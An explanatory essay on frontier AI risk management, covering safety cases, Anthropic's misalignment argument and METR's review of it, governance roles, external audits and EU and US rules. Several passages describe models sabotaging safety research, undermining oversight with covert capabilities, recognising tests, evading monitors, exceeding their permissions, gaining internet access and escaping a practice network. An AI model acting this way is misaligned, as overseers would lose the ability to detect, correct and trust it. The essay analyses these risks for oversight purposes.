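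Developers can look for shared causes of failure by testing the layers together. If testers attack one layer at a time, they will measure a 10% failure rate for each of the three layers but miss the 5% rate at which all three fail together. If they attack the whole system, a few hundred attempts should reveal that 5% rate. This works only if the attacks trigger the shared cause, so testers should also deliberately create likely causes, such as a wrong network setting.

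### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument matters because test results alone don't show that a system is safe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Industries from carmaking to healthcare now use them.

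The weather company's **claim** might be that its research agent won't send customers' data outside the company while working on the forecasting software. Its **evidence** might be 2,000 test tasks in which the agent sent no data out. This evidence alone doesn't establish the claim, because the tests might have run without the real database attached.

The **argument** explains why the evidence supports the claim. The company could argue that data can leave only through a monitored gateway, that the gateway blocks customer records, and that the tests used the same gateway and permissions as the live system. Each step is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence. A critic can challenge a single step, for example by pointing out that the agent can rent machines outside the company's network, where the gateway has no effect. Feakins and colleagues found a published AI safety argument that omitted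 this explanation and rested its claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026 contains a much larger argument of this kind. One part covers models that have wide access inside an organisation and might misuse it in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight pathways, including deliberately poor work on safety research, tampering with the training data of future models, and interference in government decisions. The argument mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model called Model 2. Six of its eight main claims cover the kinds of misalignment and the chance of stopping the harm.

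| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some contexts | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and severe, across all behaviour | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Deliberately engineered | Risk is low (Claim 8) | No separate claim |

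The remaining two claims support the rest. Claim 7 is that Anthropic's account of the possible pathways is sufficient. Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. If Claim 1 is false, Anthropic can't infer much from not having seen a model do something worse.

Anthropic, for example, supports Claim 3 with four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each make unknown severe misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with training designed to cause misalignment and a review of how the company trained the current models each make it only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic combines the four to reach "very unlikely", which is reasonable if they would go wrong for different reasons. But earlier experience and the alignment assessment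 both rely on a misaligned model showing some sign of misalignment. Suppose each would miss severe misalignment 20% of the time. Both would miss it 4% of the time if their errors were independent, but about 11% of the time if covert capabilities caused half the errors of each.

The argument for Claim 5 has a similar weakness. For harm that people could still reverse, Anthropic expects that a misaligned model would need many attempts and that monitoring would catch at least one. If a monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten (1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97). But a model that had found a reliable way to avoid notice could avoid it all ten times. Having many chances to catch a model also helps little if the harm is permanent, and Anthropic addresses threats it considers irreversible in a separate argument.

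Anthropic states four limitations of its argument. Its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, which would undermine Claim 1. Capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, so experience with earlier models would count for less. Models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks, which would weaken the alignment assessment. Some context-dependent misalignment may also be harder to find and more harmful than expected, contrary to Claim 4. Readers would learn more if Anthropic also stated how far each of these, if true, would raise its overall rating.

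That rating was "low" in August, up from "very low" in February. Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The search for those incidents also showed that finding no further cases can be weak evidence that none exist. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it discovered a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. The wider search is much better evidence, though it relied on one Claude model to judge the behaviour of others.

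### METR's review

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. The reviewers could therefore judge whether Anthropic's reasoning was coherent but could not check the underlying records. METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to a summary by the blogger Zvi. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

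An earlier review gives a more detailed example of an argument that failed even though its conclusion was right. In February, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

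METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Reviewers should therefore give separate verdicts on the risk and the argument. A developer that is not criticized for a weak argument may use it again for the next model, when the conclusion could be false.

Outside reviewers can also test individual claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Zvi, lists four that Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, will examine at OpenAI. These are that training gave models no incentive to subvert safeguards, that models don't subvert them even under strong tests, that models haven't tried to during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Evidence could prove any of these wrong, so they are more useful than a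 general claim that the models are safe.

### Are AI safety cases the real thing?

Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" from older industries without adopting enough of the practice. They object mainly to the timing. A traditional safety case starts with the design of a system and continues until the system goes out of use, whereas frontier AI cases mostly address the moment of deployment. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, and firing birds into it is only one test among many. AI developers, by contrast, tend to argue that a model is safe because they tested the finished product and found nothing wrong.

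A safety case covering a model's whole life would record what the developer removed from the training data to limit the model's knowledge of weapons. It would also record whether managers considered the risks before building a design that hides more of the model's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues warn against writing a separate case for each phase, because decisions in one phase affect the others. They fear that separate cases would lead to "paper safety", where a document merely approves a decision that people have already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has raised a similar concern and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence throughout development.

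Developers can reply that they have begun to do this work earlier. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power don't face. This defence has some merit. Nobody can reliably calculate a model's behaviour from its training method, the way an engineer can calculate much of a wing's behaviour from its shape and materials, so safety cases for models have to rely more on tests.

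The defence is a reason for an AI safety case to be less precise, but not for it to start late or leave things out. A developer can record why it chose a training method, and what dangers it considered, without a complete theory of neural networks. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Its November scheme also covers internal and external deployment, but reviewers would still need to carry findings from one stage to the next. Treating safety cases as an aspiration could also lead a developer to accept every incomplete case as good enough for now, so a framework needs a rule for missing evidence.

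### Hold, restrict or proceed

Before each stage, a developer should list the claims that must be true for the stage to be safe, and treat any claim without adequate evidence as false. The developer may proceed if the evidence supports every claim and the residual risk is within its tolerance. If some claims are unsupported but a narrower use of the model wouldn't depend on them, the developer may restrict the model to that use, provided it can show that the restriction works. Otherwise it should not proceed.

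If the weather company, for instance, has no evidence that anyone would respond to an alarm at night, it could restrict the agent to office hours, when an engineer is watching. But if the company can't show that the agent lacks access to customer data, restricting its hours wouldn't help much, and the company should wait until it has fixed the permissions.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step direction. OpenAI limited these abilities to a small group of testers, which made sense because the main worry was who would use them. The public version relied on refusals as a safeguard, so OpenAI also needed evidence that the refusals worked.

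Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, presented a different problem, which was unauthorised behaviour by the model itself. OpenAI shelved the release in late September after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against such behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Selling such a model to fewer customers would reduce the number of incidents, but it might still exceed its permissions when a trustworthy customer gave it a harmless task, so holding it back was the better choice. In the same month, after a model in training gained limited internet access, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家 reports.

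Zvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. Ending a hold by releasing a model with a new number can be proper if the developer fixed the fault. The framework should require the safety case for the new model to identify the failure that stopped the old one, explain what changed, and include tests that the old model would fail.

Anthropic's delay came earlier in the process. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would move the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the alignment of its models, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. According to Amodei, six weeks is a substantial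 delay in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies.

A hold before training is easier to extend than a hold afterwards, because the company hasn't yet used the computing power or created a model that someone could steal. KTVU reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. This is better than a wait with a fixed end, but the company will decide what counts as satisfactory when it is eager to start. It could instead publish the claims it intends to support by January and have an outside reviewer examine the evidence.

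Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is useful work, but the decision to train depends on how many serious flaws remain. To estimate that number, two teams could search the same system separately. If one finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists, the system probably contains about 100 × 80 / 40 = 200 flaws. The teams have found 140 of these, so about 60 are still undiscovered. This method assumes that the searches are independent. If both teams use the same AI model to search, they will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, so the estimate will be too low.

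## What developers must do inside the company

A rule for holding a model back is useful only if someone in the company can apply it when colleagues want to go ahead. Established risk management therefore divides the work among people with different interests. Campos and colleagues apply this division to AI developers and call it risk governance, which defines who does what and who checks how they do it.

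### Who decides, who challenges and who checks

Suppose a developer is about to release Heron, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The sales team has promised it to customers for 1 March. In late February, testers discover that a patient attacker can still get Heron to help break into a power company.

A risk owner, a senior manager responsible for one risk, should make the decision. For the misuse of Heron in cyberattacks, this could be the vice-president for cybersecurity products. Without a named owner, the testers might report a flaw to the engineers, who assume the sales team will delay the release, while the sales team assumes the engineers have fixed the flaw. The owner also needs go/no-go rules that the company wrote in advance and a quick way to escalate a risk that suddenly changes.

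The vice-president has sales targets to meet, so a chief risk officer without such targets should examine her reasoning. This executive runs the risk management process but doesn't own any of the risks. If he approved releases himself, he would have a reason to defend the bad ones. He can ask how many attacks the testers tried, and object if they tried only ten. Campos and colleagues argue that, without such a person, senior managers are likely to put deadlines ahead of safety. In many industries, a central team helps him track all the company's risks and prepares the risk information for managers and directors.

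Managers can still ignore a risk officer who only advises them. The board of directors oversees managers, usually through an audit or risk committee, and is supposed to think further ahead than they do. Without this oversight, managers can pursue short-term results and neglect risk. If the vice-president rejects the risk officer's objection to a release, the officer should be able to take it to the committee, and the release should wait for the committee's answer. This lets the officer delay a release without giving him the power to decide on it.

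Directors learn much of what they know from the managers they oversee. Internal auditors give them another source. Though employees themselves, the auditors report to the board's audit committee and may investigate any process. They might find that Heron's testers always stopped after ten attacks, whatever the written procedure required. Campos and colleagues warn that risk management without regular independent checks can become purely performative.

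All of these people depend on what junior staff notice and are willing to report. Managers have an incentive to pass on good news and leave out bad news. If each of four levels of management passes on half of the bad news it receives, the directors hear about 6% of it. An anonymous reporting channel bypasses those levels, and protection from retaliation makes people more willing to use it. Both measures matter particularly at AI developers, where staff may come across a new danger by accident.

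Many companies describe a similar arrangement as three lines of defence. Managers who take and control risks form the first line, the risk officer and his team form the second, and internal audit forms the third. The board sits above all three. The model is a quick way to check whether a job description puts one person in two lines, for example by having them both make a decision and challenge it. But it mainly describes departments, and a company can have all three lines and still employ engineers who are afraid to raise concerns. Campos and colleagues therefore treat culture as a separate part of governance, along with disclosure to the public and regulators.

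### An entry in the risk register

People in these roles need a shared, current record of each risk, called a risk register. Campos and colleagues suggest six fields for each entry. The example below shows Heron's entry in late February. It reuses the earlier figures of twenty criminal groups a year, a 0.5% chance of success for each group if the model is unprotected, and a tolerance of 1% a year.

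| Field | Entry: criminals use Heron to cause $500 million of damage |
|---|---|
| Risk owner | Vice-president for cybersecurity products |
| Risk level | Inherent 9.5% a year; residual 1.5% a year |
| Key risk indicators | Heron completes 62% of a set of hacking tasks; about 20 criminal groups a year try to misuse it |
| Safeguards and key control indicator | Refusal training, a request filter and identity checks for heavy users; in tests they cut a group's chance of success by 85% |
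| Required pairs | At 60% of the tasks, safeguards must cut the chance by 90%; at 75%, by 95%; residual risk in both cases about 1% |
| Action plan | Hold the release; engineers extend identity checks to all users by 20 March; outside testers repeat the attacks by 3 April; the owner decides on 6 April |

Anyone who reads the entry can see that Heron isn't ready, because its safeguards cut each group's chance of success by 85% and the required cut is 90%. Each group still has a 0.075% chance, so the chance that at least one of the 20 groups succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.00075)^20, or about 1.5%. The vice-president could still release the model, but her name would appear beside a residual risk above the limit.

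The company also has to update the entry when the number of attackers changes, since forty groups instead of twenty would raise the residual risk to about 3%. Campos and colleagues want all employees to have current information on each risk. This conflicts somewhat with security, because a list of weak safeguards would help an attacker. The developer could show everyone the risk level and the owner, and restrict the technical details to the people working on them.

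### Why most of the work comes before training

Heron's developer found its problem a few days before a promised release, when a delay was most expensive. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most risk management before the final training run, partly because some safeguards take a long time to build. If identity checks take four months to build, a developer that starts on them after training has to wait that long or release the model without them. Another reason they give is that commercial pressure to compromise on safety grows as the release deadline approaches.

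Developers can plan this early using scaling laws, formulas fitted to past models that predict how performance improves with more computing power and data. Heron's developer might have forecast a score of about 60% on the hacking tasks and known before training that it would need safeguards that cut an attacker's chance of success by 90%. It could then have built them in time or trained a weaker model.

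Such forecasts can be wrong, so the developer still has to test during training and update the thresholds if it finds something unexpected. Some safeguards will also be built earlier than needed because the model is weaker than predicted, but little of that work is wasted, since the next model will probably need them. After release, the developer can search its records of real requests for incidents, which are more direct evidence of harm than test scores.

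### What outside auditors examine

Internal auditors may lack the technical expertise to judge a frontier model, and they work for the company they examine. Outside auditors can help with both problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims, and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would need secure access to non-public information. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

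Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including its computing hardware, the models it uses internally and how it makes safety decisions. The contractor chats that Anthropic left unfiltered for almost a year show why. Testing the filter alone could have shown that it worked well, so an auditor would have had a much better chance of finding the gap by asking which traffic passed through it.

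The access an auditor needs depends on the question. Using the model may be enough to check how often Heron refuses dangerous requests. To check that the developer chose its risk tolerance before seeing the test results, the auditor needs dated internal records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues also list a model's internals, its training details and the company's allocation of computing power among the things an auditor may need access to.

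Since audits differ so much in depth, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell outsiders how much confidence an audit justifies.

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mainly speak about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company.
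- **AAL-3** requires auditors to take still fewer assumptions for granted. It isn't yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- **AAL-4** would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Brundage and colleagues think every frontier developer should begin with AAL-1, and those with the most advanced models should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. In Heron's case, an auditor at the lowest level might accept the developer's list of active safeguards and test whether they stop attacks. At the next level, the auditor might also compare that list with the system's records. Neither audit would reliably expose a developer that had falsified the records. A clean audit today therefore supports only limited conclusions, particularly if an AI agent could have altered the records without its developer's knowledge.

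An audit can also go out of date within days. If Heron's developer gives it a tool for running programs on outside machines, an earlier finding about attacks may no longer apply. Auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding should lapse automatically when those conditions change. Matters that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, need only periodic reviews, but a new release or a serious incident should prompt another review.

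### Secrecy, cost and who pays

Developers object that auditors would see trade secrets and security weaknesses. The concern is reasonable, since a rival could gain a great deal by copying a training method. But companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to test their network security. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only some members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The auditors could then publish a summary and give the full report to the board. Secrecy is therefore mainly a reason to control what information auditors take away.

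Cost is harder to judge because there is little experience with deep audits. Staff have to answer questions and assemble records, and a release may have to wait. A developer can shorten the delay by having auditors examine its governance and security during the year, leaving only questions about the new model for the weeks before release. Brundage and colleagues also favour automating audit procedures where possible. They call for research to make the two highest levels feasible and affordable, so developers can't yet know what those levels would cost. The supply of qualified auditors is also limited. If demand grows faster than expertise, audits may become a formality that costs money without improving safety.

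The most serious objection is that if Heron's developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor knows it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Today, developers typically negotiate a separate contract for each assessment that uses non-public information, rarely disclose the terms, and can strongly influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument was candid, but Anthropic had the right to veto it.

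Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that standard contract terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between audit firms and developers. Because these measures reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it, Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For instance, developers could contribute to a common fund that an independent body uses to hire and assign auditors.

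The paper also recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, which could withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Some of the paper's co-authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from a growing audit market. Their arguments may still be right, but this is one more reason to have somebody check the auditors.

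### How developers measure up

The most detailed comparison of developers with these demands comes from SaferAI, the organisation behind Campos and colleagues' framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance, which each count for a quarter of the total. A company scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention it and 100% if it meets it to the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

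Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%. Governance had the largest gap, with a median of 20% against a possible 75%. This is encouraging in one respect, because a developer can appoint an internal auditor without new scientific advances.

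| Duty | Best score | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk owners | Microsoft, 75% | Seven score 10% or less |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight score 0% |
| Board-level risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine score 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven score 0% |
| External audit | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |
| Channels for raising concerns | Anthropic and G42, 90% | Microsoft and xAI 75% |

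Even some of the high-scoring companies mix roles that should be separate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both approved training and deployment decisions and oversaw how the company carried out its policy. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether he belonged to the first line of defence or the second. OpenAI's leaders may make decisions without the company's Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic planned outside reviews about once a year, but only to check whether it had followed its procedures, so it could pass a review even if its model was dangerous. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

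These scores measure what companies have written down. A developer with strong but unpublished practices would score too low, and one that breaks its promises would score too high. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a document reporting its evaluation results, although it had promised in its framework to share them. Looking only at frameworks also affects the ranking. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which drew on wider evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

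SaferAI isn't a neutral judge either, because it based the criteria on its own framework and helped write G42's framework, which came third. It does publish the reasoning and quotations behind all 780 scores, so readers can check them. Some of the scores are also out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had assessed, as GovAI describes.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) makes a simpler comparison, with more favourable results. It counts how many of the same twelve companies include each of nine elements in their safety policies.

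| Element | Companies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

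METR counts all twelve companies as including accountability in their policies, yet their median governance score from SaferAI is only 20%. The results are compatible because METR counts a company that states an intention to set up oversight, whereas SaferAI asks who the overseer is, what that person can do and whom they report to. METR's count still shows what policies omit. Four of the twelve have no conditions for halting development, so they offer little guidance on what the developer would do if its safeguards fell short during training.

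The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) likewise finds that developers' frameworks rarely use explicit quantitative thresholds and don't fully match risk management standards. SaferAI scored every company below 25% for defining its risk tolerance. If Heron's tolerance had not included a number, its risk owner couldn't have known that 1.5% was too much, and an auditor would have had nothing to compare that figure with.

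The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives companies letter grades based on more than their risk management frameworks. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic led with 2.66 out of 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. No company earned better than a C+, so SaferAI's demanding criteria aren't the only reason for the low marks.

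### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

A published framework also doesn't guarantee that the people behind it will stay in place. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Responsibility passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks, according to a summary of the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026). Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself.

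OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets, including ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. As of 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story. Constantin, who had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, added the denial and noted that the division of work by subject was not in dispute.

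Who now does each job matters more than whether a "team" still existed. Separate leaders for each subject could make good risk owners, but somebody also has to look across the subjects, for example when a model's skill at hacking makes it easier to steal a model that knows a lot about biology. Jain could do this if she has the staff to combine the evidence and can take an objection to the board. If the leaders under her are also responsible for the progress of the research, they would be challenging their own work. The public accounts don't make clear whether she has that support or whether the leaders have that conflict. SaferAI had already given OpenAI 0% for a central risk function because OpenAI's framework didn't commit the company to having one, so OpenAI could reorganise this work without breaking a written promise.

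A later dispute was about the channels for raising concerns. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

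Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the details. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, and an employee can be wrong about why he was dismissed. But the three researchers warned that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Staff who are unsure what they may tell an outside investigator will tend to say less, which will weaken the audit. A developer can avoid much of this by agreeing in writing, before an audit begins, what staff may share with the auditors. If it later wants to fire someone over those conversations, the board's audit committee should review the case first.

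## What policymakers require and decide

A developer can appoint a risk officer, hire auditors and set a risk tolerance, but a year later it can dismiss them and raise the tolerance. Only a public authority can prevent this if the developer is unwilling to bind itself. The role of public authorities in a risk management framework is to set the level of risk that developers may impose on other people, require each developer to have a framework and disclose it, check that developers comply, and stop systems that are too dangerous.

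| Job | Where a public authority does it | Where it is left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the tolerated risk | Neither the EU nor the US has set a level | Everywhere at present |
| Requiring a framework | EU, California, and New York from January 2027 | US federal level |
| Checking compliance | The EU's AI Office; Illinois through required audits from 2028 | The White House Accord, under which companies work with auditors of their own |
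| Stopping a system | The European Commission; the US government, by using export controls | California and New York, which rely on fines |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to such models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts completed in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these requirements. Providers that don't sign it must show by other means that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

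The ten commitments in the safety and security chapter closely follow the risk management cycle. Suppose the developer of Heron, the model that is good at finding software flaws, wants to sell it in Europe. The developer has to write a framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It then has to assess four risks, however unlikely it thinks they are: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for other risks. OpenAI dropped manipulation from its list of critical risks in 2025, but as a signatory it still has to assess that risk for Europe.

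For each risk, the developer tests the model, builds a risk model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with acceptance criteria it wrote beforehand. These have to include measurable tiers of risk, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer has to reduce it before going ahead. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report on the model that explains the decision. The developer also has to say who in the company is responsible for each of these tasks.

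The Code therefore covers most of what a framework needs, but it lets the developer set its own risk tolerance. Heron's developer could accept a 1% yearly chance of a major cyberattack and a rival could accept 5%, and each could write a reasoned defence of its figure. The AI Office may find a defence unconvincing, but it has no figure of its own to compare with the developer's.

The public also sees less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, fine providers, and demand that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers apply to models on the EU market, so they are harder to use on a model that a company keeps entirely for its own use.

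### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, their capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security of model weights, and how they manage the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use.

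SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, it specifies no probability, which a risk tolerance also needs.

A company that must keep its published promises has a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Zvi takes as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to. Zvi reports that Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, complained that the compliance document contains nothing binding on internal deployments, and that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable when a policy changes several times a year, but if a company can meet a legal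 duty with a document that restricts it very little, the duty mainly produces disclosure. Lawmakers could prevent this by specifying minimum commitments as well as the topics a document must cover.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and borrows most of its structure from SB 53. It is stricter about incidents. According to Mondaq, developers must report an incident within 72 hours, even if they only have good reason to believe one occurred. The Act lacks SB 53's protections for whistleblowers, probably because New York already has laws protecting them. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can charge developers fees, write detailed rules and publish yearly safety reports. In the long run the office may matter more than the shorter deadline, because it can tighten its rules without a new law.

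Illinois' SB 315 fills the largest hole in the other two laws, with annual independent audits from 2028.

| | EU Code and AI Act | US state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Required contents | Risk identification, analysis, acceptance criteria, safeguards, security, responsibilities, and a report on each model | California: thresholds, safeguards, security, governance and internal use, plus a report on each model. New York: largely the same |
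| Audit | Independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions; the AI Office can also test models | California and New York: none required. Illinois: every year from 2028 |
| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York: 72 hours |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

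The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. The rules differ, for example, on the agent that escapes from a practice network and copies files from a hospital. The EU Code calls for a report within five days if the model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer might still have to report the escape if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the agent escaped without such deception, the developer might not have to report it to California. Under the US agencies' October practices, the same event would be a control incident, and the agencies would ask for a voluntary report.

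The penalties also differ in size. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion, while California's maximum fine for one violation equals about ten minutes of that revenue. The state fines may still deter developers through embarrassment and the threat of lawsuits, but the amounts can hardly affect a decision about a release worth billions.

### Federal testing and the White House Accord

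No US federal law requires a frontier developer to have a risk management framework. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finalised a framework for testing these models by the beginning of August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive".

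A columnist at Semafor points out that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars. But he thinks the secrecy around AI tests hides very little, since the science of AI safety is immature and most of the knowledge is in the private sector. In his view, the tests mainly give the government early warning of new abilities, including hacking abilities that it would want to keep quiet. This justifies keeping some results and test questions secret, particularly as a developer could train a model to pass known questions, but it doesn't justify hiding the standard a model has to meet. Unless that standard is public, outsiders can't tell whether a tested model met it, or whether a standard existed at all.

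On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with four layers (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company monitors its models and prevents them from getting into other people's systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the problems are fixed.

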